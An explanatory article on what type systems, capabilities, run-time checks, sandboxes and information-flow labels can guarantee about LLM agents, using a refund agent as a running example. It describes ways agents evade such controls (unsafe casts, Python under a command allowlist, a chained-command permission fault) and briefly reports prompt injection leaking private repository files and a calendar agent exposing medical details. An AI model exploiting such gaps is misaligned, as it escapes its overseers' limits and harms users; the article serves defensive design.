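# What typed functional programming can and cannot guarantee about agent systems

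## What does a type check promise, and which parts of an agent can be typed?

Typed functional programming builds software out of functions and gives every function and piece of data a type, a label that fixes which values may go in and which may come out. Haskell, OCaml, Scala and Lean all support it. Before a program runs, a type checker examines its code and rejects it if the types are inconsistent. Programmers have used such checks since the 1970s to rule out whole classes of mistakes, and researchers have since extended them to cover file access, secrecy and mathematical proof.

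Several groups of programming-language researchers now apply the same checks to AI agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calls tools and sees their results. The model's behaviour comes from trained weights, which a type checker cannot interpret. The ordinary code around the model, called the scaffolding, builds prompts, runs tools and keeps state. Types apply to the scaffolding, so what they can guarantee about the whole agent depends on how the scaffolding connects to the model.

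### The refund agent

Take a customer-service agent for an online shop. It reads emails, looks up orders and issues refunds. Its parts look like this as Haskell signatures, where `::` means "has type" and the last item after the arrows is what the function returns:

```haskell
readEmail    :: EmailId -> IO Email              -- tool
lookUpOrder  :: OrderId -> IO Order              -- tool
issueRefund  :: OrderId -> Cents -> IO Receipt   -- tool
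buildPrompt  :: Email -> Order -> Prompt         -- scaffolding
model        :: Prompt -> IO Text                -- language model
score        :: Transcript -> Score              -- reward code
```

The reward code runs only during training, when it turns a record of the agent's behaviour into the score that training increases. The list omits the code that the model writes, because that code does not exist until the agent is at work. Many agents now answer with a short program instead of a single tool call, for instance one that fetches a customer's last three orders and refunds the duplicate. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for this design: one program can combine several tools with the logic that connects them, it uses fewer tokens, and an auditor can read it.

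### What soundness covers

If the scaffolding passes an email to `issueRefund` where an amount belongs, the type checker rejects the program. Type soundness is the theorem that a program the checker accepts cannot produce a specified class of errors when it runs. Milner (1978) proved it for a small functional language in *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming* and summarized it as well-typed programs cannot "go wrong".

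"Wrong" had a narrow meaning there. Milner gave the language a special error value called "wrong", which a program produces only when the condition of an if-then-else is neither true nor false, or when the program tries to apply something that is not a function. Under his definition of what it means for a value to have a type, the error value has none. The theorem is that a well-typed expression always evaluates to a value of its type, so it can never produce the error value. The proof takes the language's six forms of expression one at a time and shows that if the parts of an expression evaluate to values of their types, the whole does too.

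A type check doesn't catch errors outside its stated class. In Milner's definitions, a computation that never ends belongs to every type, so a well-typed program may loop forever. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025) builds a type analysis for a small teaching language that ignores division by zero and reads of uninitialized variables. Similarly, the type `Cents` allows a refund of $4,000 on a $40 order.

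The theorem is narrow, but it covers every input, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody chose. Møller and Schwartzbach show a short C program full of memory errors that occur only when the program starts with exactly 42 arguments. A test suite will miss them all unless it includes that case. A type checker derives the type of the whole program from the types of its parts without running it, so its conclusion holds whichever email arrives. This is especially useful for an agent, because its inputs are messages from strangers and text from a model, and no tester can list them all.

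### Effects in the signature

A pure function does nothing except return a result, and the result depends only on its arguments. Anything else a computation does, such as writing a file or sending money, is an effect. In Haskell the type shows the difference:

```haskell
refundDue   :: Order -> Int
refundPaid  :: Order -> IO Int
```

The first function calculates a number from the order. The second returns a description of an action. When the runtime carries out that action, it produces a number and may also move money. *Towards Automated Formal Verification of Backend Systems with LLMs* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compares a wrapper like `IO` to a box that holds the side effect until something outside triggers it. Any function that performs such an action must have `IO` in its own type, so a programmer cannot hide a payment inside a function that returns a plain `Int`.

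*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) turns this into a safeguard for a calculator that answers questions by running Haskell programs written by a model. The scaffolding asks the model for a program of type `Int`. Suppose a user asks it to delete every file on the server and then compute the factorial of 5, and the model writes that program. The checker rejects it because the deletion has type `IO`, so no filter has to look for the word "delete". Haskell has features that can hide an effect inside a pure type, but a compiler flag selects Safe Haskell, a restricted dialect that leaves them out. The paper also counts exceptions among the things that `Int` forbids, which slightly overstates the guarantee, because in Haskell a division by zero can have type `Int` and still stop the program.

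### Types that state properties, and proofs that are programs

A dependent type is a type that can mention values. Xu and colleagues give the examples of a list whose length is exactly *n* and an integer within certain bounds. In Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant (a program that checks formal proofs), a refund that cannot exceed what the customer paid looks like this:

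```lean
structure Refund (paid : Nat) where
  amount : Nat
  ok     : amount ≤ paid
```

`Refund 4000` is the type of refunds on an order that cost 4,000 cents. To make one, a programmer has to supply an amount and, in the second field, a proof that the amount is within the limit. For 2,500 cents, Lean can find the proof by calculation. For 5,000 cents, no proof exists, so the program does not compile.

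A proof can sit in a field of a record because in Lean a proof is itself a program. This is the Curry–Howard correspondence. The survey article *Propositions as Types* traces it to 1934, when the logician Haskell Curry noticed that one can read the type of a function from A to B as the proposition "A implies B". In 1969 William Howard circulated a manuscript that extended the reading to "and" and "or", and proposed what are now called dependent types to stand for "for all" and "there exists". Under this reading a proof of "A and B" is a pair that holds a proof of each, and a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. For the shop:

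```lean
theorem within (refund item order : Nat) :
    refund ≤ item → item ≤ order → refund ≤ order :=
  fun h₁ h₂ => Nat.le_trans h₁ h₂
```

The first two lines state that if a refund is no larger than the item's price, and the item's price is no larger than the order total, then the refund is no larger than the order total. The last line is the proof, a function that takes evidence for the two premises and combines it with a fact from Lean's library. Lean checks that the function has the stated type. If it does, and the checker itself has no fault, the proposition holds for all numbers. A program that never finishes could have any type, as in Milner's language, and would then prove anything, so proof assistants accept a program as a proof only if they can establish that it will finish.

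### Why checkers reject harmless programs

No checker can reject exactly the programs that would misbehave. This follows from a theorem Rice proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953). For any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, no general method can decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

Møller and Schwartzbach argue one case from the halting problem, Turing's result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it ever stops. Suppose an analyser could always tell whether a variable *x* keeps the value 17, and it is given a program that sets *x* to 17, runs a second program, and sets *x* to 18 if the second program finishes. Then *x* stays at 17 exactly when the second program runs forever, so the analyser would have solved the halting problem. If the program refunds every order in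 the database instead of setting *x* to 18, the same argument shows that no perfect checker for the refund agent can exist. Møller and Schwartzbach also prove that, even for programs that always halt, no analysis can decide in every case whether a program may fail.

Type checkers avoid this problem by checking an easier property, whether a program is well typed, which can be decided from how the parts of its text fit together. As a result, a checker rejects every program it cannot show to be well typed, even if the program is harmless. Møller and Schwartzbach give the example of a function that stores a pointer in a variable, overwrites it with 42 and then adds 87. The function would run without trouble, but their checker rejects it because each variable can have only one type throughout a function. Milner conceded that his system also excludes some useful expressions, and wrote that he was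 not clear how burdensome it is to do without them.

The rejection of harmless programs seems to be a light burden for a language model. In ELBA, Zhou and colleagues' Haskell system, the model receives any type error and rewrites the program. Across 2,688 benchmark runs, the model averaged 0.13 retries per run, and seven runs ran out of attempts. These figures include rejections of both faulty and harmless programs, so needless rejections account for only part of them.

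### The model as an opaque function

The model's type is just `Prompt -> IO Text`. It needs `IO` because the program calls an external service, and the same prompt may return different text next time. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) makes this precise by defining a conversation as a list of prompts and responses, where each response is a random sample from a distribution that depends on everything before it. Nothing in this definition makes true responses more likely than false ones. The agent loop is ordinary code around that sampling. When a response contains a tool call, the code runs the tool and puts the result into the next prompt.

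Types can govern what goes into this function. `buildPrompt` takes one email and one order and is pure, so it has no means of fetching another customer's records. They can govern what comes out as well, if the scaffolding accepts only text that it can parse into a fixed set of answers:

```haskell
data Decision = Approve Cents | Decline Reason | AskHuman
```

Types can also restrict what follows a decision, for example by allowing a payment only after an `Approve`, but they can't check whether the decision is correct. When an email claims that a parcel never arrived, approving and declining are both well-typed, so a wrong choice produces no type error.

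Types can narrow a model's choice without settling it. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a developer asks the model to "parse" some strings and then sorts the results by year. Haskell infers from the sorting function that each result must be a `Date`, and ELBA passes that expected type to the model so that it doesn't return a duration. The type doesn't determine whether "03/04" falls in March or April, so the model still has to guess.

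Zhou and colleagues prove that adding calls to an opaque model to a typed language preserves every property that its type system already enforced. They treat the model as an oracle, an arbitrary function that may return any program. When the scaffolding calls the model, the checker examines the returned program. If the type is right, the program replaces the call and runs; otherwise the call yields nothing. The proof replaces each call with ordinary code that performs the same steps, starting with programs that have no nested model calls and working up through deeper levels of nesting. This leaves an ordinary well-typed program, so the original soundness theorem applies. Because the oracle can be any function, the result holds even if an attacker controls the model, but only for properties that the types already expressed and only if the scaffolding is in the typed language too.

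### Scaffolding, model-written programs and reward code

Developers can apply types to an agent in three places, and the scaffolding is the most familiar because people write it. *λ_A* (2026) argues that the configuration files developers use to connect models and tools already amount to programs in the lambda calculus, the small language of functions that underlies Haskell and Lean. It also argues that treating the files as such programs makes type safety and guarantees of termination possible. The paper's proofs take up 1,519 lines in the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq) and have no gaps.

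Xu and colleagues applied formal proof to backend systems of the sort that a tool like `lookUpOrder` would call. They had language models translate the systems from Scala into Lean, then had a model search for proofs that each part behaves as its documentation requires. When the search failed, the model tried to prove the opposite, which would confirm a bug. The proofs covered over half of the test requirements at an average cost of $2.19 per API. The translation is the weak point, because a language model wrote it and the proofs apply to the Scala code only if the Lean version matches it.

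The second place to apply types is in the programs that the model writes. TACIT, a system by Odersky and colleagues, type-checks only these programs. An existing agent in any language sends TACIT snippets of Scala, and TACIT runs the ones that compile. Its type system tracks capabilities, which are values that give the code holding them permission to use a resource. ELBA uses one typed language for both the scaffolding and the model's programs. TACIT is easier to adopt because the agent doesn't need to be rewritten. ELBA also checks the retry loops and prompt-building code, where a careless line could undo what checking the snippets achieved.

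The third part is reward code, where a bug can change what the model learns to do without crashing anything. The signature `Transcript -> Score` has no `IO`, so the score can depend only on the transcript. But if a reward model, a second trained network, grades the tone of the agent's replies, the reward code also contains an opaque function.

### Three kinds of guarantee

Guarantees about typed agents fall into three kinds, which fail in different ways. Some are checked before the agent runs, some are enforced by typed code at run time, and some are proved under a stated assumption about the model.

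The calculator is an example of checking a program before it runs. The checker rejects a bad program before it can do any harm, and, as Odersky and colleagues point out, the check adds no monitoring overhead while the program runs. But the checker can use only what is in the program text.

Much of what the refund agent needs to know is elsewhere. Whether an order belongs to the person who sent the email is a fact in a database. Typed code can still make it impossible to skip the question:

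```haskell
confirmOwner :: Customer -> OrderId -> IO (Maybe OwnOrder)
refundOwn    :: OwnOrder -> Cents -> IO Receipt
```

`Maybe` means that the answer can be "none". If the library hides every other way of making an `OwnOrder`, and `refundOwn` replaces `issueRefund` as the only route to a payment, then no well-typed program can pay out before the ownership check has succeeded. The check itself happens at run time, so a refusal may come halfway through a task, after the agent has told the customer to expect the money. ELBA's file library works similarly. Its types require a token for each path, and a run-time test follows symbolic links and rejects any path that leads outside the permitted folder.

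Garby and colleagues give the clearest example of a proof that depends on an assumption. Their agent language has no static types. Every value carries a security label at run time, and they prove in Lean that the interpreter enforcing these labels keeps its security properties for every program in the language. The proof assumes that the model's responses depend only on the current conversation. If a provider's service remembered one customer's conversation while answering another, the theorem would still be true but would no longer apply to the agent. Odersky and colleagues face the same issue with a helper model that summarises confidential documents. The summarising function's type shows that it holds no capabilities, but whoever runs the infrastructure determines whether the service behind it retains earlier inputs.

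How much such an assumption weakens a guarantee depends on what it requires of the model. Zhou and colleagues' theorem requires almost nothing, since the model may return any program. The assumption that a service keeps no memory between calls concerns an engineering fact that somebody can audit. An assumption that the model recognises fraudulent refund requests would be a much weaker basis for a guarantee, because only trials on sample emails could support it.

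## Can types stop an agent from acting beyond its permissions?

The refund agent's tools can look up and refund any order in the shop, although each email it handles concerns a single customer. A developer can add an instruction to the prompt, such as "only refund orders that belong to the sender", but the model may not follow it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examined how existing agent programs constrain their models. The programs enforced 78% of their constraints in code, but 67% of the constraints at the prompt stage were only requests to the model, including 268 that code could have decided. Only 207 of the 5,017 constraints limited what the model was able to do.

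A type checker can enforce such limits if the model acts by writing programs, which the scaffolding runs only if they are well typed.

### One program instead of many tool calls

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the appeal of this design with an agent that compiles bibliographies, where every entry must come from DBLP, a database of computer-science papers. If the agent has an ordinary code interpreter, it can search, sort and filter in one program, but it can also call the standard file-writing function and add an entry that the model made up. The developer can prevent this by replacing the interpreter with a fixed set of tools, one of which fetches an entry and writes it to the file in a single step. But then the model can no longer process the results in code, and has to read the entries one by one to find, for example, the earliest. If the model writes typed programs instead, it can run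 any computation on the results, and the checker rejects any program that writes to the file except through an approved function.

Ordinary types are too weak to keep an agent within its permissions. *LACUNA* (2026), which treats a call to the model as a typed gap in a Scala program that generated code fills, points out that such types constrain the form of an action but not whether the agent is authorized to take it. For example, a refund on a stranger's order has the same form as a permitted refund, so it passes the type checker. The checker therefore needs types that record permissions, which both TACIT and ELBA provide. In TACIT, a permission is a value that the program holds, while in ELBA it is part of the type of the whole computation.

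### TACIT: permissions as values

A TACIT program can write to a file only by calling a method on the file's capability. Safe code cannot create a capability from nothing, so other code must provide it. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced capabilities in 1966 as unforgeable tokens that control access to a computer's resources. Mark Miller's 2006 thesis developed the version for programming languages, in which code has authority over an object only if it holds a reference to that object.

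Older capability languages, such as E, enforce this only at run time. Scala 3 adds capture checking, which records in a value's type the capabilities that the value can use. Suppose `f` is a file:

```scala
(s: String) => f.write(s)      // type: String ->{f} Unit
```

This function takes a string, writes it to the file and returns `Unit`, Scala's type for a result that carries no information. The braces hold the capture set, here just `f`, which the compiler infers from the function's body. The set must include every capability the function uses, though it may include others. A function of type `String -> Unit`, with no braces, captures nothing and is pure. A pure function can be used wherever the program allows one that uses `f`, but using a function that captures `f` where a pure one is required is a type error.

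For the refund agent, the shop could offer these tools:

```scala
abstract class Till extends caps.SharedCapability:
  def lastOrders(n: Int): List[Order]
  def refund(id: OrderId, amount: Cents): Receipt

def requestTill[T](email: EmailId)(block: Till^ => T): T
```

The first line defines `Till` as a capability, and the `^` in the last line makes the compiler track it. `requestTill` is the only source of tills. It opens a till for the customer who sent the email, passes it to a block of code, and closes it when the block ends. `T` is the type of the block's result. Odersky and colleagues use the same pattern for files, web hosts and external commands.

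The compiler accepts this program:

```scala
requestTill(email): till =>
  val recent = till.lastOrders(3)
  recent.find(_.isDuplicate).map(o => till.refund(o.id, o.total))
```

It fetches the sender's last three orders and refunds a duplicate if it finds one. The block returns either a receipt or nothing, and neither gives access to the till.

The compiler rejects this one:

```scala
val refundLater = requestTill(email): till =>
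  (id: OrderId, amount: Cents) => till.refund(id, amount)

refundLater(someOrder, 4000)
```

Here the block returns a function that would pay out after the till has closed, perhaps while the agent is handling someone else's email. The function has type `(OrderId, Cents) ->{till} Receipt`. `T` describes a value that leaves the block, so it cannot mention `till`, which exists only inside. No choice of `T` fits, so the code doesn't compile and no money moves. Hiding the function in a list or an outside variable doesn't help, because the rule applies to any value that retains the capability. TACIT also offers sessions in which definitions persist from one snippet to the next, and there the agent can keep a receipt but not a till.

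Models make this mistake in practice. Odersky and colleagues list programs the compiler rejected in their test runs, including one in which the model tried to return a list of file handles from a file block. The compiler also rejected a harmless program, in which the model had written a helper that prints the first five lines of a file. The model had declared the helper's parameter as `FileEntry`, a type with an empty capture set, but the file handle did capture something. Declaring the parameter as `FileEntry^` would have fixed the error.

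An old complaint about capabilities is that programmers must pass them by hand through every function on the way to the one that needs them. Scala can pass them implicitly, which keeps the model's programs short. However, Scala's documentation calls capture checking "highly experimental and unstable".

### Closing the loopholes

None of this works if a program can override its own types. Full Scala allows that through casts, which tell the compiler to treat a value as having a different type. A model could cast `refundLater` to a pure function and take it outside the block. Generated code must therefore stay within a restricted part of the language, which Scala's *Safe Mode* documentation defines by six rules. Four ban features that could prevent the compiler from tracking a capability: unchecked casts and pattern matches, a module of unsafe operations, annotations that switch checks off,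 and reflection, which lets a running program inspect and call objects in ways the compiler can't check. The fifth requires capture checking to be on, including for changes to stored data. The sixth allows code to use a global object only if the object is also safe, since otherwise a library call could write a file without the types showing it.

Some libraries need the banned features. Their developers can mark them `@assumeSafe`, and the compiler then accepts them as safe without checking. One example in the documentation wraps an unrestricted mailer in a function that asks the user before sending anything. As the software company VirtusLab points out, generated code cannot use the annotation, because otherwise a model could mark its own program as safe.

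Safe mode permits exceptions because almost any operation can run out of memory or divide by zero. An exception leaves a block without passing through its result type, so checking that type would not stop an exception from carrying out the till. The compiler therefore treats exception classes as pure, which means that they cannot hold a capability.

The first releases of TACIT fell short of this design. According to the README in the project's code repository, lampepfl's *TACIT*, they used a validator that searched generated code for forbidden patterns in place of the compiler's safe mode, which the developers planned to adopt later. Anyone who added a database tool also had to add patterns that blocked direct access to the database. The guarantee therefore depended on how well the list of patterns caught forbidden code. The README also recommends turning off the agent's built-in file, shell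 and network tools. If they stay on, the model can bypass the type checker by using them instead of TACIT.

### ELBA: permissions as types of computation

ELBA relies on effect types, which have a separate history. In 1988, John Lucassen and David Gifford published a type system that lists a function's effects alongside its result. Around 1990, Eugenio Moggi showed that a mathematical structure called a monad can describe many kinds of effect uniformly, and Haskell's `IO` is a monad. In 2009, Gordon Plotkin and Matija Pretnar introduced handlers for algebraic effects, which let a program name its own operations and define what they do in a separate piece of code. Scala's capture checking belongs to both histories, since Odersky and colleagues note that it is also an effect system whose effects are the captured capabilities.

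`IO` is too broad a permission for an agent, because a program of that type may do anything. ELBA's bibliography agent has to produce a program of type `BibIO` instead. Such a program can call three library functions, which search DBLP, fetch an entry, and append an entry to the file. It can't call the standard file-writing function directly, because that function has type `IO`. The append function accepts only a `Trusted Bib`, and the library hides the constructor that would make one from ordinary text, so a program can get a `Trusted Bib` only by fetching it.

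The same method gives the refund agent its own effect type:

```haskell
module Shop (Shop, OwnOrder, runShop, confirmOwner, refundOwn) where

newtype Shop a   = MakeShop (Customer -> IO a)
newtype OwnOrder = MakeOwnOrder OrderId

runShop      :: Customer -> Shop a -> IO a
confirmOwner :: OrderId -> Shop (Maybe OwnOrder)
refundOwn    :: OwnOrder -> Cents -> Shop Receipt
```

The first line lists what other code may use. `MakeShop` and `MakeOwnOrder` are missing from it, so a model-written program can't wrap an `IO` action as a `Shop` action or mark an order as having passed the ownership check without running that check. The scaffolding calls `runShop` with the email's sender and the model's program, so the program can't choose which customer the check uses. The earlier `confirmOwner` took the customer as an argument, so a program could have passed the check by naming the order's real owner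 instead of the sender.

The developer asks for such a program with a single function:

```haskell
agent :: Defs -> Prompt -> t
```

`Defs` lists the functions that the model may use, and `t` is whatever type the surrounding code expects. If that type is `Shop ()`, the program may use the shop's operations and returns nothing. The expected type is the whole policy. The developer doesn't have to repeat it in the prompt, because ELBA passes it to the model.

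`agent` produces one complete program and has no loop of its own. When the next step depends on a result, the program can call `agent` again with that result in the new prompt. Haskell infers the type of the inner call from its position. Inside a `Shop` program that type is `Shop`, so the sub-agent inherits its parent's limits. An inner call of type `IO` would not fit there, so the parent cannot loosen those limits, but it can tighten them, for example by having a sub-agent judge a complaint and return a `Decision`, a type that permits no payment. The types cover tool calls but not the query to the model, so even a sub-agent with no permitted effects sends its prompt to the company that runs the model.

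In TACIT, an outer agent would pass a sub-agent some of its own capabilities, and the compiler would reject any sub-agent code that used others. Odersky and colleagues leave a full test of this to future work.

### ELBA's guarantee and its premises

Zhou and colleagues' theorem extends whatever Haskell enforces for all well-typed programs to the entire agent, but only if the scaffolding, including its control flow and retry logic, is also typed. That condition is hard to meet in full. In their experiments on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, the tools were Python programs running in a separate process from ELBA. Their proof describes an agent's behaviour as a sequence of tool calls, so it covers which calls the agent makes but not what happens inside a tool. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool called `write_file`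 that writes a file, as described, but also reports the size of the content to a metrics service. Similarly, if a shop's `refundOwn` calls an outside payment company, the types guarantee that only confirmed orders reach the company, but no proof covers what the company does next.

Another premise is that Haskell enforces its types. *Safe Haskell*, a chapter in the manual of GHC, the main Haskell compiler, lists ways in which ordinary Haskell would defeat a restricted effect type. The function `unsafePerformIO` lets code typed as pure perform any action, and Template Haskell, a feature for generating code, can reach hidden constructors. The Safe Haskell dialect forbids both and limits which modules the code can import. Some permitted modules are labelled `Trustworthy`, which means that their authors claim they are safe but the compiler has not checked. The dialect also offers no protection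 during compilation. Certain compiler options start other programs, so the scaffolding must never let the model choose the options.

Safe Haskell also doesn't define what counts as dangerous. *Unintuitive facts about Safe Haskell* (ezyang, 2012) points out that a command that deletes every file on the machine is valid Safe Haskell, because its type, `IO`, shows that it may have any effect. The host program has to refuse untrusted code of that type. If a developer asks ELBA for a program of type `IO ()`, the theorem still holds but provides no protection.

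The proof also assumes that the model always returns the same program for the same request and that sub-agents nest only to a fixed depth. The depth limit is easy to set in a configuration file. Real models vary their answers, but this doesn't affect a rule such as "never pay on an unconfirmed order", because every program the model might return has to pass the same check.

### What waits until the program runs

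Adam and colleagues show why some checks must happen at run time, using the example of a tool that writes to whatever path it receives. A purely static analysis must allow for every possible path, so it would have to reject the tool even if every path it actually received were inside the permitted folder.

Both systems leave such questions to library code that runs with the program. TACIT's `requestFileSystem` rejects a path outside the chosen folder when the program tries to open it, and the library compares web hosts and external commands with lists of permitted ones. ELBA resolves file paths at run time too. In the refund agent, the work divides like this:

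| Question | What settles it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Does the program write files or contact websites? | Type checker | Before it runs |
| Does it keep a till after the block ends? | Type checker | Before it runs |
| Does it pay on an order without the ownership check? | Type checker | Before it runs |
| Does order 1042 belong to the sender? | Database lookup in the library | While it runs |
| Does a file path lead outside the permitted folder? | Path resolution in the library | While it runs |
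| Is a web host on the permitted list? | Comparison in the library | While it runs |

The types ensure that a program can access files or issue refunds only through the library, which checks whether each action is allowed. A mistake in the ownership lookup would therefore let a bad refund through even if the program had passed every static check.

A system can do all the checking at run time. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) proposes a design for coding agents, CapScope, in which a capability is a pair Cap[*e*, *φ*], where *e* is a kind of effect, such as reading or writing, and *φ* is a condition on the arguments. The scaffolding holds a set of these pairs. A tool call proposed by the model is covered if some pair has the right kind of effect and the call's arguments meet its condition. For refunds, *φ* could require that the order belongs to the sender.

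*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that some decisions have to wait until just before a call runs. Its example is an email add-on whose code always calls `send_email(body)`, with written instructions that tell the model how to compose the body. The instructions describe a fixed template in a harmless version and tell the model to copy a password into the email in a malicious one. The code and interface are identical, so a check that looks only at those must give both versions the same verdict, and the paper proves that a sound check of this kind must keep both under supervision. Just before the email is sent, the actual body can be compared with the user's request. PACE checks each call at that point against permissions derived only from the user's authenticated request, so nothing the model writes can create or widen a permission.

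Run-time checks of this kind suit agents that make ordinary tool calls, and they don't require a typed language. But they may block an action halfway through a task, whereas a type error prevents the program from starting.

### Permission rules and sandboxes

Many agents today rely on permission rules that match shell commands against patterns. Zhou and colleagues cite a fault in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from March 2026. When the model joined several commands with `&&`, the agent checked only the first against its list of forbidden commands. Fixing that fault doesn't remove the general weakness. A rule that blocks reading `denied.txt` can miss a command that uses Python to open the file, because the rule checks the command's text, not its effect. ELBA's checker avoids the problem because the model's program is already in the language that the checker analyzes, and a file operation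 has the same type however the model writes it.

When no rule covers an action, agents often ask the user to approve it. Odersky and colleagues warn that people tire of these requests and stop reading them. The requests can also be hard to judge. Zhou and colleagues reproduce a single shell command that changes folder, edits a configuration file, runs a test script and redirects the output, which the user must approve or reject as a whole.

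Sandboxes are sturdier because they run in the operating system or in a container (a sealed-off environment for a program) and confine whatever runs inside, in any programming language, to certain folders and network addresses. However, because the operating system controls access by file and connection, it can grant or refuse access to the order database but cannot restrict a program to the orders of the customer who sent the current email. Zhou and colleagues add that a typical sandbox has a fixed list of folders, whereas a program can narrow a capability as it runs and hand the narrower one to a sub-agent. The permission also need not correspond to anything physical, and could cover all the files on one branch of a code repository.

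Adam and colleagues try to get some of this precision by putting a small sandbox around each effect and configuring it anew for every request. A tool server may handle several users' requests at once, each under a different policy, so one sandbox around the whole server cannot suit every request. Tool developers could forget to add these sandboxes, so a static analysis checks the tool's code for any effect that lacks one. Like TACIT, this design uses a static check to ensure that no code can avoid the run-time check.

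Types and sandboxes also fail in different circumstances, which is a good reason to use both. A bug in the compiler or in the Java virtual machine that runs Scala could let a program bypass the restrictions its types impose, but a sandbox would still contain it. A sandbox won't detect when a program reads a confidential file through one permitted channel and sends it out through another.

### External commands and misuse within a grant

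TACIT's types constrain only Scala code. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that when a program starts an external command, the only remaining protection is the list of permitted commands. They advise limiting the list to specific safe commands, such as `git diff`, and adding a sandbox where security is critical. However, an example in TACIT's library documentation permits `python`. A Python script can read or delete any file that the operating system lets it reach, so permitting `python` lets a program bypass TACIT's limits on file access. TACIT's strict mode blocks commands such as `cat` and `rm`, but a Python script can do the same work without them.

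Nor can types prevent misuse of a permission that the program properly holds. How much room that leaves depends on how narrowly the developer drew the permission. For a test with simulated retail customers, Odersky and colleagues gave models a typed version of a shop's tools, copied one for one from the existing untyped descriptions. The IDs of users, orders and payment methods are all plain strings in it:

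```scala
def cancelPendingOrder(orderId: String, reason: String): Order
```

This type check accepts a program that cancels a stranger's order, and also one that supplies a user's ID where the order's ID belongs. Translating an agent's tools into a typed language therefore adds little protection by itself. The till is a much narrower permission because it works only for the sender of one email. But a program that refunds all three of the sender's recent orders still type-checks, just like one that refunds only the duplicate. The model could write the faulty program because it misread the email or because it followed an instruction hidden in it.

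## Can types stop secrets leaking out and injected text steering the agent?

A permission covers one action at a time, but leaking a secret usually takes two, reading it and sending it. Suppose the refund agent may read the shop's internal notes on an order, including suspicions of fraud, and may also reply to customers. A program that pastes a note into a reply leaks it without violating either permission, because neither restricts moving data from one tool to the other.

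Such a leak can happen without an attacker. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent with tools to list events, change events and send email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. It clashes with a work meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and reveals details of the appointment in its email to colleagues. A rule against sending email after listing events would prevent this, but the agent could then no longer look at the calendar and tell people what had changed.

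Prompt injection is a flow in the opposite direction from a leak, from an untrusted source into an action. The two can combine, as in a GitHub case cited by Doshi and colleagues, where injected instructions led an agent to publish the contents of files from a private repository in a public one. Information-flow control addresses both by labelling data and refusing certain flows between labels.

### Labels and what may flow where

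In 1976 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning proposed arranging labels in a lattice. A label lattice consists of a set of labels, an order that determines which label may flow to which, and an operation called the join, which gives the lowest label above any two. The simplest lattice in the work of Garby and colleagues has two marks, U for untrusted and S for secret, and so four labels:

| Data in the refund agent | Label |
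|---|---|
| The shop's refund policy | { } |
| A customer's email | {U} |
| An internal fraud note | {S} |
| A summary of the email and the note | {U, S} |

Data may flow to any destination whose label includes all of the data's marks. The refund policy can therefore go anywhere, but the fraud note can't go to a destination labelled { } or {U}. The join of two labels is their union, so the summary carries both marks.

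The S mark tracks confidentiality (who may learn the data), and the U mark tracks integrity (who may have influenced it). Tools that affect the outside world accept only data with certain labels. The tool that replies to customers should reject anything marked S, and the tool that pays refunds should reject an amount marked U.

A real shop needs more than two marks, because Ana's address may go to Ana but not to Ben. For their banking experiments, Garby and colleagues label values with the sources that influenced them and the parties allowed to read them. Joining two labels combines their sources and keeps only the readers that both allow. In the experiments, a payment goes ahead only if the recipient's account number is trusted and the recipient may read the amount, subject and date.

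### Noninterference

Labels are supposed to ensure noninterference, which means that if the agent runs twice with the same public inputs but different secrets, the public outputs must be the same. For example, changing the fraud note from "none" to "suspected" must not change the reply to the customer. The integrity version replaces "secret" with "untrusted" and "public" with "trusted", so changing the email must not change any value labelled as trusted.

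A language model complicates this definition because its answers vary by chance, so two runs may differ even if nothing leaks. The probabilistic version compares distributions instead of single outputs. For every public input *p*, every pair of secrets *s* and *s′*, and every public output *o*:

P(*o* | *p*, *s*) = P(*o* | *p*, *s′*)

Suppose the agent approves a certain kind of request 70% of the time when the note reads "none" and 40% of the time when it reads "suspected". A single reply doesn't prove what the note says, but someone who collects enough replies can work it out. The equation rules out this leak. It also rules out using fraud notes to decide refunds, which the shop may want to do, because the customer can see the decision. Practical systems therefore need a controlled way to make exceptions.

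### Leaks through branches

Copying a secret into a public variable is an explicit flow, and tracking it is easy because the label travels with the value. An implicit flow carries information through the program's choice of branch. J. S. Fenton described the classic example in 1974, and Denning rewrote it as conventional code:

```
tmp  = true
copy = true
if secret then tmp  = false
if tmp    then copy = false
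```

Suppose a monitor watches this program run and marks a variable as secret whenever the program changes it inside a branch that depends on a secret. If `secret` is true, the third line runs and the monitor marks `tmp`. The condition on the last line is then false, so `copy` stays true and public. If `secret` is false, `tmp` stays true and public, so the last line sets `copy` to false and the monitor leaves it public. In both cases `copy` ends up equal to `secret` without a secret label. The monitor misses the leak because it observes only assignments that run, and the information comes from one that was skipped.

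A check made before the program runs can examine both branches and reject the third line for changing a public variable under a secret condition, whether or not the condition is true. A run-time monitor can instead use a rule by Thomas Austin and Cormac Flanagan, which stops a program before it changes a public variable inside a secret branch. A run with a true secret then stops at the third line, and a run with a false secret finishes. The value no longer leaks through `copy`, but an observer who notices whether the program finished still learns one bit.

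### The model's context as a channel

A tracker can follow each value separately through ordinary code, but not through a language model. Agents usually append each tool's output to the model's context, where, as Doshi and colleagues point out, it can influence all later reasoning. No one can reliably tell which words of a reply depended on an injected sentence, so a sound tracker must give the whole reply the join of the labels of everything in the context. Once the context contains a customer's email, everything the model writes afterwards is labelled untrusted, even text unrelated to the email.

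Restricting the answer to a fixed set of options doesn't change this. The refund agent's `Decision` type allows only three forms of answer. The word `Approve` comes from the shop's own code, but the email may have caused the model to choose it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, therefore tracks what influenced a value as well as where its characters came from. Santos-Grueiro also requires a trusted source for the decision to make the call, because untrusted text may have caused the agent to issue a refund a second time even if every field is correct.

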